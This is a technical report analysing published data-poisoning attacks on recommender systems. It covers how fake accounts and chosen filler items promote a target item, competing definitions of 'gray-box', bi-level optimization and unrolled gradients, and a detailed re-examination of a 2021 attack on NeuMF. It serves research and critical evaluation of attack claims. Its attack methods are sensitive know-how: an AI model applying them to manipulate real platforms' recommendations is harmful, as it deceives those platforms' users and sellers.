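# Gray-box poisoning attacks on deep-learning recommenders, and how far their reported success holds in practice

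## Recommenders, fake users and the meanings of "gray-box"

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a catalog too large to browse, such as a streaming site's films or an online shop's products. Many recommenders learn what to pick from the recorded behavior of all their users, and anyone who can open an account can add to that record. In a poisoning attack, someone opens fake accounts, uses them to rate or click on chosen items, and waits for the platform to train its recommender on the resulting data. If the attack works, the platform recommends an item of the attacker's choice to more real users. Older papers call this a shilling attack or an injection attack, and *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces research on it back to 2002.

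Published attacks on deep-learning recommenders often look strong. A real attack's strength depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. Many researchers assume the attacker has partial knowledge of the system and call the attack "gray-box", but they disagree on what the term covers.

### From a table of clicks to a ranked list

Collaborative filtering predicts one user's tastes from the behavior of others. It uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds the user's rating of the item, say one to five stars, or a 1 if the user clicked on or bought it. Researchers call ratings explicit feedback, and clicks and purchases implicit feedback. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) uses implicit feedback because real systems have much more of it.

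Almost all the cells in a table of users' ratings are empty. MovieLens-100K, a set of film ratings used throughout the attack literature, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, so about 6% of its table is full, which is dense for this field. The Amazon video ratings used in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) fill only 0.09% of their table.

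Training fits a model to the table, and the model then predicts a score for every empty cell. To recommend K items to a user, the system drops the items the user has already rated, sorts the rest by predicted score and shows the top K. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes this procedure. All the models below follow much the same steps and differ mainly in how they compute the score.

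Matrix factorization gives each user and each item a short vector and uses the dot product of the two vectors as the score. WRMF (weighted regularized matrix factorization) chooses the vectors by least squares, so that the scores come close to the ones and zeros in the table. It weights errors on the ones more heavily (twice as heavily in Tang and colleagues' example) because a zero may only mean that the user never saw the item.

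Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR) is a training objective based only on the order of items. It takes an item the user has chosen and one the user has not, and adds a penalty of −log σ(chosen item's score − other item's score), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty shrinks as the chosen item's score rises relative to the other's. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective for graph models too, but papers also write "BPR" to mean plain matrix factorization trained this way.

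NeuMF (neural matrix factorization) keeps two sets of vectors. It multiplies the vectors in one set, as in ordinary matrix factorization, and passes the other set through a multilayer perceptron, a stack of simple neural-network layers. A last layer merges the two results into a score. The perceptron lets the model represent combinations of tastes that a dot product cannot.

An autoencoder compresses a whole row or column of the table through a narrow layer, then approximately reconstructs it. Empty cells that have high values in the reconstruction become recommendations. ItemAE uses item columns, while Mult-VAE uses user rows and adds some randomness to the compressed version.

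Graph models treat users and items as points in a network, with a line between them for each interaction. LightGCN gives every point a vector, repeatedly mixes in the vectors of its neighbors, and then scores each user-item pair by the dot product of their vectors. The older recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked uses a simulated random walk instead of a neural network. The walk starts from the user and jumps back there with a fixed probability at every step, and the system recommends the items where the walk spends the most time.

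### What a fake user adds

Each fake account adds an ordinary-looking row to the table. The row contains a high rating or a click for the target item, which the attacker wants to promote, and entries for some other items, called filler items. In the basic attack, the attacker assumes that the platform cannot tell these rows from the rest and so trains on all of them. The resulting recommender is the victim model. An attacker who cannot see the victim model trains their own recommender, the surrogate model, and designs the fake users against it. Transfer is the effect that fake users designed against the surrogate have on a different victim model.

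The filler items that fake users rate alongside the target largely determine which real users will see it recommended. Suppose an attacker wants to promote an unknown thriller, and fifty fake users give top marks to it and to ten well-known thrillers. In matrix factorization, training fits vectors to these ratings. The fake users share ten columns with real thriller fans, so their vectors end up close to the fans' vectors. Training also gives the target a vector that scores highly against the fake users' vectors, so it scores highly against the fans' vectors too. The connection is easier to see in a graph model, where a path runs from a real fan to a well-known thriller, then to a fake user, and then to the target.

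Without filler items, the fake users would have nothing in common with real users. But adding more filler items does not always improve the attack. Fang and colleagues found that the best number depended heavily on the dataset, and Huang and colleagues suspect that some fillers compete with the target item for places in the recommendation list.

The attack size is the number of fake users as a percentage of the number of real users. Most experiments use values between 0.5% and 5%. On a platform with a million users, even 1% means 10,000 accounts, as Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndirectAD*, and platforms limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register. A small percentage can also give the attacker a large advantage when items have few ratings. In the Amazon video data, an average item has between four and five ratings. A 1% attack adds about 51 fake users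 who all rate the target, which gives it more than ten times as many ratings as an average item. On MovieLens-100K, 1% is nine fake users, and an average film has 59 ratings. Fang and colleagues found the Amazon data easier to attack and attributed this to its sparsity, which makes it easier for fake users to resemble many real ones. The number of ratings the fake users add to the target probably contributes too.

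Attackers could also take over real users' accounts and change their histories. Tang and colleagues leave this aside as an ordinary computer security problem, and most of this literature does the same.

### Hit ratios, and two ways to state a gain

Nearly all the studies measure success by the hit ratio (HR@K), the share of real users whose top K recommendations include the target item. The studies differ slightly in which users they count. Nguyen and colleagues count real users they set aside for testing, while Mao and colleagues count users in a group that the attacker wants to reach.

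If every user gets K recommendations from a catalog of N items, the hit ratios of all the items add up to K, so the average item has a hit ratio of K/N. For lists of ten on MovieLens-100K, that is 0.6%. This average is a useful baseline because many published hit ratios are small. For example, the attack of Huang and colleagues brought the hit ratio of randomly chosen films on this dataset to 1.5% at an attack size of 5%, about two and a half times the average.

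A rise in the hit ratio can be stated as an absolute gain, in percentage points, or as a relative gain, which is the same rise divided by the hit ratio before the attack. Take 10,000 real users, 100 fake ones and lists of ten:

| | Users shown the item before | Users shown the item after | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure item | 20 (0.2%) | 120 (1.2%) | 1 point | 500% |
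| Popular item | 2,000 (20%) | 2,100 (21%) | 1 point | 5% |

The attacker has won 100 extra viewers in both cases. A seller would care about the 100 viewers, but 500% makes the better headline.

The abstract of Fang and colleagues' paper contains the well-known claim that an attack with 1% fake users can get a target item to "580 times more normal users in certain scenarios". The figure comes from unpopular items in the Amazon data, where HR@10 rose from 0.0001 to 0.0576. With 5,073 real users, this means the average target went from reaching about half a user to reaching about 290. That is a large effect, and the absolute gain of 5.75 percentage points is a much more reliable measure of it than the multiple, which is sensitive to rounding. A printed value of 0.0001 could stand for anything from 0.00005 to 0.00015, which would put the multiple between roughly 380 and 1,150. When an item starts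 at zero, as the unpopular films did in the MovieLens-100K tests of both Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, the relative gain is undefined.

### Two attacks that need almost no knowledge

Shyong Lam and John Riedl proposed the random attack in 2004. Each fake user gives the target the highest rating and picks filler items uniformly at random. If the system uses star ratings, the attacker draws the fillers' ratings from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of all ratings in the system, so that they look ordinary. Click data doesn't need this step because it has no rating values.

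The bandwagon attack takes some of its fillers from popular items, which have many users, so the fake users overlap with more real people. In the version that Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both tested, a tenth of the fillers are popular items and the rest are random. Fang and colleagues measured popularity by high average ratings, while Huang and colleagues used the number of interactions where the data consisted of clicks.

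An attacker can get what these attacks require from the catalog, a bestseller list and a rough idea of how people rate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore classify both as black-box attacks. Cheng and colleagues mark both as needing the victim's data, which, taken literally, is true of the averages.

Most experiments use these two attacks as baselines. They matter because comparing a sophisticated attack with a random one shows how much the extra knowledge and computation helped. In the Amazon scenario with the factor of 580, the random attack alone raised the hit ratio from 0.0001 to 0.0317, a little over half of the gain, but on MovieLens-100K it did nothing for unpopular films. So a large gain over the clean system can mean that the attack is well designed, or that the system was so easy to manipulate that almost any fake users would have worked.

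### Five definitions of "gray-box"

A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of poisoning in general, gives the model's architecture and a subset of the training data as two examples of what a gray-box attacker might know. These are very different kinds of knowledge, and research on recommenders has never settled on one of them.

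Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the ratings and knows that the victim is a random-walk recommender, but does not know its restart probability. In the experiment, the attacker assumes a restart probability of 0.3, while the victim runs with other values.

Huang and colleagues' gray-box attacker "only knows the algorithm and the training data". In practice, the surrogate and victim were both NeuMF models but had different numbers of perceptron layers.

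Other teams assume the attacker has no knowledge of the recommender model, but they differ on how much data the attacker has. *On Detecting Data Pollution Attacks On Recommender Systems Using Sequential GANs* (Shahrasbi, Mani and colleagues, 2020), a study from Walmart's research laboratory, gives the attacker a certain percentage of the data distribution. The attacker also gets some help from the system, because some of the fake accounts first browse normally and collect the recommendations they receive. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a software library for comparing attacks and defenses, allows only part of the training set, while *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows all the real data.

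| Study | Data the attacker sees | What the attacker knows of the model | What the attacker must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2018 | All ratings | The algorithm | Its parameter, the restart probability |
| Shahrasbi and colleagues, 2020 | Part of the data distribution | Nothing, apart from recommendations to their own accounts | The rest of the data and the whole model |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | All training data | The algorithm | The exact network |
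| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Part of the training data | Nothing | The rest of the data and the whole model |
| Xie and colleagues, 2026 | All real data | Nothing | The whole model |

Suppose an attacker collects every rating in a shop, knows nothing about its recommender, and designs fake users against WRMF, while the shop actually runs LightGCN. Xie and colleagues would call this a gray-box attack. Fang and colleagues would call it black-box because the attacker does not know the algorithm, and *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes the same distinction. The scheme in *RecAD* does not exactly cover this case, since its gray-box attackers see only part of the data and its white-box attackers see the model as well. Shahrasbi and colleagues write that their own gray-box attack would become white-box if the attacker could see all the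 data, although the attacker would still not know the algorithm.

If the attacker can collect only a fifth of the ratings, the experiment fits Wang and colleagues' definition of gray-box. Mao and colleagues use "black-box" for the same position, in which the attacker has part of the data and doesn't know the model.

Papers also classify individual attacks differently. RevAdv, introduced by Tang and colleagues, needs interaction data and a surrogate model but no information about the victim model. Nguyen and colleagues call it AIA and list it as gray-box. Cheng and colleagues use "gray-box" only when the attacker knows the algorithm but not its parameters, so RevAdv would be black-box by their definition.

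Gray-box settings differ in how hard they make the attack. In Fang and colleagues' gray-box test, the surrogate is wrong in only one number, while in Xie and colleagues' setting it may be the wrong kind of model entirely. A finding that an attack "still works in the gray-box setting" is therefore weak evidence about real platforms in the first case and much better evidence in the second.

The confusion also affects arguments about realism. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) calls gray-box attacks unrealistic because platforms protect the inner workings of their systems. But it counts access to a subset of the training data as gray-box, and that can be easy to get. Ratings on Amazon and Yelp are public, as Huang and colleagues note, and a crawler can collect them. The objection seems right about algorithms, which platforms rarely disclose.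 It is also partly right about recommenders that learn from clicks and viewing times, which outsiders can seldom see. Wang and colleagues think that user data in general is becoming harder for attackers to obtain.

It is clearer to describe the attacker's knowledge of the data and of the model on separate scales. Data knowledge is how much of the victim's interaction data the attacker can see. It ranges from only the catalog and its bestsellers, through some of the users or some of their ratings, to the complete table. Model knowledge ranges from nothing, through the type of algorithm, to the architecture and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and finally the trained parameters. Tang and colleagues already set out their assumptions this way, with full or partial knowledge of the data and optional knowledge of the model. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*,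 a survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), also treats an unknown model and unknown data as separate obstacles. From here on, this report states both kinds of knowledge whenever it uses "gray-box".

Some attackers can also see the recommendations that the live system shows to their own accounts, as in the Walmart study. This is different from having the training data or the model, although the recommendations give hints about both, so it should be mentioned separately wherever an experiment allows it.

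An attacker who has the data but knows nothing about the model can still train a surrogate and hope that the attack transfers to the target. An attacker who knows only the algorithm still needs the data to train a surrogate, unless data from a similar platform is close enough.

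## Theory: the optimization problem and where the attacker's knowledge enters

An attacker with a surrogate model can test an attack before opening any accounts. They add fake rows to a copy of the data, train the surrogate on it, and count the real users who would now see the target item. Then they change the rows and try again. Tang and colleagues state this as a bi-level optimization problem, which is a minimization with a second minimization inside it. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) had already posed almost the same problem for matrix factorization. Everything the attacker has to know or guess appears in the formulas, so they help in judging how realistic an attack is.

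### One minimization inside another

Let X be the table of real users' interactions, F the table of fake users' interactions, and θ the model's parameters, such as its user and item vectors. The attacker's problem is then:

Outer problem: choose F to minimize A(R(θ*))

Inner problem: θ* = the θ that minimizes L(X, θ) + L(F, θ)

L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits a table. The inner problem is ordinary training on real and fake rows together, with the same loss for both. R(θ*) is the scores the trained model predicts for real users, and A is the attack loss, which is small when those scores favor the target item. The attacker controls only F, with limits on the number of fake users and the number of items per fake user.

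To promote an item t to everyone, Tang and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss:

A = −Σᵤ log [ exp r(u,t) / Σᵢ exp r(u,i) ]

Here r(u,i) is the predicted score of item i for real user u. The fraction converts a user's scores into shares that add up to 1, and the user's loss is the negative logarithm of the target's share. Suppose a user's scores are 2 and 1 for two ordinary items and 0 for the target. The target's share is then 9% and the loss is 2.4. If the attack raises the target's score to 2, its share becomes 42% and the loss falls to 0.86.

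The attacker wants a high hit ratio, but gradient methods cannot optimize it directly because it stays flat until the target enters a user's top K, then jumps. The cross-entropy loss changes smoothly, but it also falls when the target rises in a user's ranking without reaching the top K, for example from 5,000th place to 500th.

Other attacks use other losses. Li and colleagues add up the target's predicted ratings. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, compare the target only with the items already on each user's list. With 1% fake users on Amazon music ratings and full knowledge of the system, their attack reached an HR@10 of 0.249, against 0.180 and 0.199 for two versions of the 2016 attack. The attacks also choose fillers differently, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. The hit ratio rose slightly, to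 0.257, when they optimized for only 400 selected users instead of all 8,844. So either the loss does not match the hit ratio exactly, or the attack did not find the best possible fake users, or both.

### What the attacker has to assume

The model in the inner problem should be the victim model. An attacker who doesn't have it substitutes a surrogate, so even a perfect solution is optimal only for the surrogate. Xie and colleagues describe the effect on other models as "uncertain and largely uncontrolled", and they add a third optimization to find an unfavorable model near the surrogate.

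The attacker also needs the real data, X, both to train the surrogate and to compute the attack loss, which is a sum over the real users in X. Users missing from the attacker's copy therefore affect neither the surrogate's training nor the loss.

An attacker who knows the type of model still needs the training loss and the hyperparameters. In WRMF, the hyperparameters include the length of the vectors, the extra weight on ones, the strength of regularization (a penalty on large vectors) and the number of training steps. Each of them affects θ*, and an outsider cannot observe any of them directly.

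The inner problem also assumes that the platform retrains from scratch on exactly X and F. A real platform might delete suspicious accounts first, update its existing model with each day's clicks, or collect weeks of new data between the attacker's crawl and the next training run. Training also starts from random values, so a neural model can end up with a different θ* each time, even on identical data. Huang and colleagues warn that this randomness can mislead an optimizer that takes small steps.

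Li and colleagues assume the attacker knows the algorithm and its parameters. They defend this as a worst-case test and point out that an insider could leak both. This is a sensible way to test a defense, but full knowledge doesn't guarantee the most damaging attack, because the attacker can still optimize badly.

### An invented example: a plan that works on one model and fails on another

Suppose a shop recommends one item to each user of item P. It picks the item most closely linked to P that the user doesn't already have. P has 100 users. Item Q has 4 users, all of whom also use P. The target item, T, has 20 users, none of whom use P.

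The attacker believes the shop measures the link between two items by counting the users they share. Association-rule recommenders work roughly this way, looking for items that often occur together (Fang et al., 2018). By this count, Q's link to P is 4 and T's is 0. The attacker registers five fake users who each take P and T, which raises T's link to 5. The 96 real users of P who don't have Q will now see T instead of Q.

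But suppose the shop uses cosine similarity, which divides the number of shared users by the square root of the product of the two items' user counts. With the fake users included, P has 105 users and T has 25. T's similarity to P is 5/√(105 × 25), or 0.098, while Q's is 4/√(105 × 4), or 0.195. Q scores higher because all of its users also use P, whereas most of T's don't, so the attack gains none of the 96 users.

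Mistakes about the data can spoil the plan too, even when the attacker has guessed the rule correctly:

| What happens | T's link to P | Q's link to P | Item shown to the 96 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assumption is right | 5 | 4 | T |
| The shop uses cosine similarity | 0.098 | 0.195 | Q |
| The attacker sees only two of Q's users and sends three fake users | 3 | 4 | Q |
| Two new customers take P and Q before the shop retrains | 5 | 6 | Q |

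More fake users can make up for a wrong guess. With 12, T would also win by cosine similarity, 0.200 to 0.189. So an attacker who doesn't know the rule can still succeed, but needs more than twice as many accounts as in a test where the attacker knows it.

### Searching for good fake users

In the example, the best plan was easy to find by hand. In general it isn't. With 100 fake users and 300 items, the fake table has 30,000 cells, and each can be 0 or 1, which gives 2^30,000 possible tables. RevAdv, the attack of Tang and colleagues, therefore uses gradient descent:

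1. Start with an initial fake table.
2. Train the surrogate on the real and fake data for a set number of steps.
3. Compute the attack loss from the surrogate's predictions for real users.
4. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each cell of the fake table, how much the loss would change if the cell's value rose slightly.
5. Move every cell a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and convert the results back to zeros and ones.
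6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The conversion in step 5 is necessary because gradients need continuous values and clicks are binary. In their first experiment, Tang and colleagues turned every cell at or above 0.2 into a click. Attacks on star ratings handle this differently. Li and colleagues' gradient attack picks each fake user's fillers at random and optimizes only the ratings. The two attacks by Fang and his coauthors, from 2018 and 2020, use the optimized values only to choose the fillers, then draw the fillers' ratings from a normal distribution, much as the random attack does.

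Step 4 is the difficult one. By the chain rule, the gradient has two parts:

dA/dF = ∂A/∂F + (∂A/∂θ*) · (∂θ*/∂F)

The direct term, ∂A/∂F, is the change in the loss if the trained parameters stay fixed. The other part, the retraining term, is the change that occurs because different fake data lead to different trained parameters. In a WRMF model trained by gradient descent, the direct term is zero because the fake data influence predictions only by shaping the user and item vectors during training.

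### The term that earlier attacks left out

Tang and colleagues examined four earlier optimization-based attacks and concluded that all four "completely ignored" the retraining term. If so, these attacks were weaker than they could have been, and anyone who tested a recommender with them would have underestimated its vulnerability.

The criticism best fits the matrix factorization attacks of 2016 and 2020, although "completely" is a little too strong even for them. Both derivations let the item vectors respond to the fake ratings, but they treat real users' vectors as unaffected and assume that a fake rating changes only the vector of the item it rates.

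This second shortcut leaves out the main way fillers help. In the earlier example of the unknown thriller, ratings of well-known thrillers move the fake users' vectors close to those of real fans, and the target's vector follows. A gradient that holds the fake users' vectors fixed omits this effect. It includes only a filler rating's effect on the filler's own scores, which matters to the attacker mainly because the filler competes with the target for places on the list.

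Of the other two attacks, the 2018 one targets a random-walk recommender, which has no trained parameters and therefore no retraining term to ignore. Fang and colleagues solve a set of equations for how its recommendations change with the fake ratings. In *Adversarial Recommendation*, an early version of the remaining attack, Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) estimate the gradient by retraining the recommender on slightly altered fake data and comparing the results, so the estimate includes the response of the parameters. The estimate is rough because they alter the data in only a limited number of directions and, to save time, continue each training run from the previous parameters.

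Tang and colleagues also object, not quite correctly, that all the earlier experiments used the same model as surrogate and victim. The 2018 study also tried its fake users on matrix factorization. Where the surrogate and victim were the same, knowing the victim model makes an attack look stronger than a real one would be, while an incomplete gradient makes it look weaker. The old white-box results are therefore not an upper limit on what a real attacker could achieve.

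### The exact gradient and two cheaper ones

Tang and colleagues compute the retraining term by unrolling the training. Each training step turns the current parameters into slightly different ones by a known formula:

new θ = old θ − α × (gradient of the training loss at old θ)

where α is the step size. The fake data appear in the training loss, so every step depends on them. Starting from the attack loss and working backward through the steps, the attacker can add up the effect of each fake cell at every one of them. Machine-learning libraries automate the calculus.

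The drawback is that the attacker has to store the surrogate's parameters from every training step, so memory and extra time both grow in proportion to the number of steps. At four bytes per parameter, a surrogate with 10 million parameters takes up 40 megabytes, and saving it at each of 1,000 steps takes 40 gigabytes. The attacker must also repeat the whole computation each time the fake table changes.

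One way to reduce computation is to unroll only the last few training steps. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) proved in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* that the resulting gradient error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept if the training loss is strongly convex near the solution, meaning it curves upward in every direction. Matrix factorization does not strictly meet this condition, because rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every score unchanged, so the loss has flat directions. The theorem makes the shortcut plausible for recommenders but doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

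The other way is to choose a surrogate with a useful direct term and skip the unrolling. Tang and colleagues propose ItemAE. Its input item columns include the fake users' cells, so its predictions depend on the fake data even when its parameters stay fixed. This approach needs almost no extra time or memory. An attacker can also combine the two methods by unrolling some of ItemAE's training steps.

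Tang and colleagues compared these options on artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. They gave each user and item a random vector of 20 numbers and recorded a click when the dot product of the two vectors was high enough, so 12% of user-item pairs had clicks. They trained the surrogate for 100 steps in each of 50 rounds and repeated the experiment five times.

With WRMF as both surrogate and victim, unrolling all 100 steps brought the target's HR@10 to 0.568, or about 511 of the 900 real users. Unrolling only the last five steps brought it to 0.368, or about 331 users, which is 65% of the hit ratio from full unrolling. The attack hardly changed how well the model recommended other items, so a platform that monitored only overall accuracy would probably have missed it.

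These hit ratios are weak evidence about real systems, because the attack size was 11%, far above the usual range, and the attacker knew the data and the model exactly. The comparison between the two gradients is more informative, though Tang and colleagues warn that the 65% could be quite different for other data and surrogates.

With ItemAE, the direct term alone gave a weaker attack, and unrolling many steps improved it considerably, which supports the criticism of earlier work. But unrolling all 100 steps did not give the best result, even though this gradient was exact. Tang and colleagues suggest that small errors in the gradient act as noise that helps the search escape poor solutions.

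*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) offers another possible explanation. When unrolling is used to approximate the gradient for a fully trained model, the error can grow during the early training steps before it shrinks. The paper's bound on this error includes a term proportional to k·ρ^(k−1), where k is the number of steps and ρ, a number below 1, is the factor by which each step reduces the remaining distance to the solution. For ρ = 0.9, this term rises for the first nine steps and then declines. Leaving the early steps out of the gradient reduces the error, so partial unrolling can be more accurate than full unrolling when training stops early. However, the paper does not test recommenders, and its proofs require every training step to bring the parameters closer to a single solution, which may not hold for a neural autoencoder.

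It is also unclear how much the missing term matters outside artificial data. When Tang and colleagues used real check-in records, unrolling part of ItemAE's training mostly brought no improvement, although the unrolled WRMF attack usually did better than the older kind. Earlier tests probably understated the danger, but we can't determine by how much from the toy experiment.

Even with these shortcuts, the attacker has to retrain the surrogate after every change to the fake data. For a deep model, this could mean thousands of training runs on the full dataset. Huang and colleagues considered that impractical for large recommenders, so their attack on NeuMF uses a heuristic instead.

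## A controlled experiment in detail: the 2021 attack on neural matrix factorization

In February 2021, Huang, Mu and colleagues presented their attack on NeuMF at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. They called it the "first systematic study" of poisoning attacks on deep-learning recommenders. That claim depends on the word "systematic", because Tang and colleagues had used a neural surrogate, ItemAE, the year before. But most earlier attacks targeted older kinds of recommender, and the NeuMF attack became a common baseline for later work. Its published results are detailed enough to calculate how many real people each attack reached and how much of that reach came from the attacker's knowledge.

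### Working backward from a successful attack

Huang and colleagues use a heuristic instead of a gradient search. They train a copy of the recommender, which they call the poison model, until it recommends the target item widely, as the victim would after a successful attack. They then use the items this model predicts a fake user would like as fillers.

As the attack loss for a real user u, Huang and colleagues use:

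l(u) = max{ log s(u) − log r(u,t), −κ }

Here r(u,t) is the target's predicted score, s(u) is the lowest score on the user's current top-K list, and κ is a margin, which equals 1 in the experiments. If the last item on a user's list scores 0.3 and the target scores 0.1, the loss is log 3, or about 1.1. It falls to 0 when the target's score reaches 0.3 and the target is about to enter the list. Because of the margin, the loss keeps falling until the target scores about 2.7 times as much as the lowest item on the list. After that, this user no longer influences the attack. The margin gives the attacker some room for error, since the victim's scores will differ from the poison model's.

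The cross-entropy loss in RevAdv keeps falling as the target's score rises, even for users who already see the target, whereas this loss stops falling at the margin and so leaves more weight on the other users. Like the cross-entropy loss, it falls as the target's score rises even when the target stays off the list. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowers the loss as much as a rise from 0.03 to 0.3, though in the example only the second would bring the target level with the list.

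The complete loss for the poison model is:

L + λ · [ ‖r(v)‖² + η · Σᵤ l(u) ]

L is NeuMF's ordinary training loss, and the sum runs over real users who have not yet rated the target. The term ‖r(v)‖² is the sum of the squares of all the scores that the model predicts for v, the fake user under construction. Keeping it small is a rough substitute for the limit on how many items a fake user may rate. The experiments use λ = 0.01 and η = 100, which gives the attack losses the same weight as L and the squared scores a hundredth of that weight.

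The attack builds fake users one at a time:

1. Add a row for a new fake user, with a click on the target item.
2. Pre-training: train the poison model on the real data and the fake users so far, using only L, until it resembles the victim.
3. Poison training: continue with the complete loss, so that the model recommends the target to more real users.
4. Take the model's predicted scores for the fake user, multiply each by the item's "selection probability", and choose the items with the highest results as fillers.
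5. Lower the selection probability of the chosen items, add the finished fake user to the data, and start on the next one.

L stays in the loss during poison training because the platform's training would never produce a model that no longer predicts real tastes. Huang and colleagues therefore check the poison model's accuracy on held-out data.

Step 4 relies on the fact that training pulls predicted scores toward recorded clicks, so a high predicted score suggests that the user clicked on the item. If the desired model gives the fake user a high score for some film, a click on that film should help move the victim toward the desired model. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a click can fit a model well without doing much to produce that model. The method never calculates the retraining term, so it needs only one round of pre-training and poison training per fake user, or 47 rounds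 for a 5% attack on MovieLens-100K.

The selection probability is a discount on items that the attacker has already used, and it involves no random draw. It starts at 1 for every item, and the attack multiplies it by a constant δ each time it chooses the item. With δ = 0.9, an item chosen five times has a selection probability of 0.59. If its predicted score is 0.9, its adjusted score is 0.53, so the attack chooses an unused item with a score of 0.6 instead.

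Without the discount, the poison model would tend to select the same fillers repeatedly, and the target would gain links to only a few items. In an example with 47 fake users on MovieLens-100K, the most common filler appeared 13 times. On the Last.fm music data, where δ was 0.3, no filler appeared more than twice. The discount also made the attack stronger on MovieLens-100K, where the best δ was around 0.9.

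### The data, the victim and the competing attacks

Huang and colleagues used three datasets, including MovieLens-100K and the larger MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users, 3,706 films and about a million ratings. They turned all the star ratings into clicks, so the ratings the attacker gives to fillers matter only for getting past a fraud detector.

The third dataset records which artists users of the music site Last.fm had tagged. Huang and colleagues repeatedly removed users and artists with fewer than ten interactions, which left 701 of 1,892 users and 1,594 of 17,632 artists. They drew unpopular targets from the remaining artists with fewer than 12 interactions, so every such target had 10 or 11, whereas unpopular films on MovieLens-100K had fewer than six ratings. A real attacker might well want to promote a more obscure artist.

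For each test, the researchers picked ten random target items and ten unpopular ones, or five of each on MovieLens-1M to save time. Each fake user clicked on the target item and 30 filler items. The researchers retrained the victim model 30 times and averaged the hit ratios.

The 2021 study compared its attack with the random attack, the bandwagon attack and the gradient attack that Li and colleagues designed for matrix factorization. In all four, every fake user clicks on the target item, so the attacks differ only in their filler items, the other items the fake users click on. In the main tests, the NeuMF attacker knew all the training data and the network's structure and hyperparameters.

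NeuMF was a popular research model but a questionable stand-in for the models real platforms use. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) introduced it and reported that it clearly outperformed matrix factorization. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020), Rendle, Krichene and colleagues repeated the comparison with a carefully tuned matrix factorization model and got the opposite result. On MovieLens-1M, each model had to rank one film the user had rated among 100 the user had not. Matrix factorization put that film in the top ten for 72.9% of users, and NeuMF did so for 70.9%. Rendle and colleagues, who worked at Google, also concluded that multilayer perceptrons require too much computation to pick items from a large catalog in production. Even a perfect attack on NeuMF would therefore not show how well the attack works on platforms that use other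 models.

### How many people the attacks reached

At an attack size of 5%, the attacker adds 302 fake users to MovieLens-1M. The results for random targets were:

| Attack | HR@10 | Real users who see the target | Gain in users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0017 | 10 | – |
| Matrix factorization attack | 0.0060 | 36 | 26 |
| Random | 0.0069 | 42 | 31 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0080 | 48 | 38 |
| NeuMF attack | 0.0099 | 60 | 50 |

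The bandwagon attack, which needs little more than a list of popular films, achieved 77% of the NeuMF attack's gain. With complete knowledge of the data and the model, the NeuMF attack reached about a dozen more users out of 6,040. The matrix factorization attack used all the data but assumed the wrong kind of model, and it did worse than choosing filler items at random.

Knowledge mattered more in some of the other tests. This table gives the number of additional real users that each attack reached at an attack size of 5%:

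| Dataset and targets | Fake users | Random attack | Bandwagon attack | NeuMF attack | NeuMF attack, per fake user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random | 47 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 0.25 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 47 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 0.41 |
| Last.fm, random | 35 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 0.44 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 35 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 0.32 |
| MovieLens-1M, random | 302 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 0.16 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 302 | 14 | 21 | 36 | 0.12 |

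For unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, well-chosen fillers made the attack about eight times as effective as random ones. For randomly chosen artists on Last.fm, well-chosen fillers added only two people to the 13 whom the random attack reached. The advantage on Last.fm also shrank as the attack grew. The random attack achieved 55% of the NeuMF attack's gain with 1% fake users and 88% with 5%. On MovieLens-100K, the random attack's gain stayed at a little over 40% of the NeuMF attack's.

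The last column is the absolute gain divided by the attack size. On MovieLens-100K, for example, the hit ratio of random targets rose from 0.0025 to 0.0151, a gain of 1.26 percentage points. Dividing that by the attack size of 5% gives 0.25. In these six tests, the attacker needed between two and eight fake accounts for every additional person who saw the target. If the ratio for MovieLens-100K held on a platform with a million users, 50,000 fake accounts would put the target in front of 12,600 more people, some of whom would click on it. The attack could still pay if accounts are cheap or if each one can promote several items, but this gain is much less alarming than the multiples in the paper.

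The most striking relative increase was for unpopular artists on Last.fm, which the attack brought to "about 52.6 times more normal users". Their hit ratio rose from 0.0003 to 0.0161, so the average target reached 11 users, up from 0.2. By the same calculation, the random attack reached 38 times more users without any knowledge of the model.

Huang and colleagues also concluded from relative gains that unpopular items benefit much more than random ones. They suggest that unpopular items have fewer related items competing with them for places on the lists. But when gains are counted in people reached, unpopular targets gained more only on MovieLens-100K, and random targets gained more on the other two datasets. On Last.fm, random targets gained 15 people and unpopular targets gained 11, although the relative gains were about 9 and 53.

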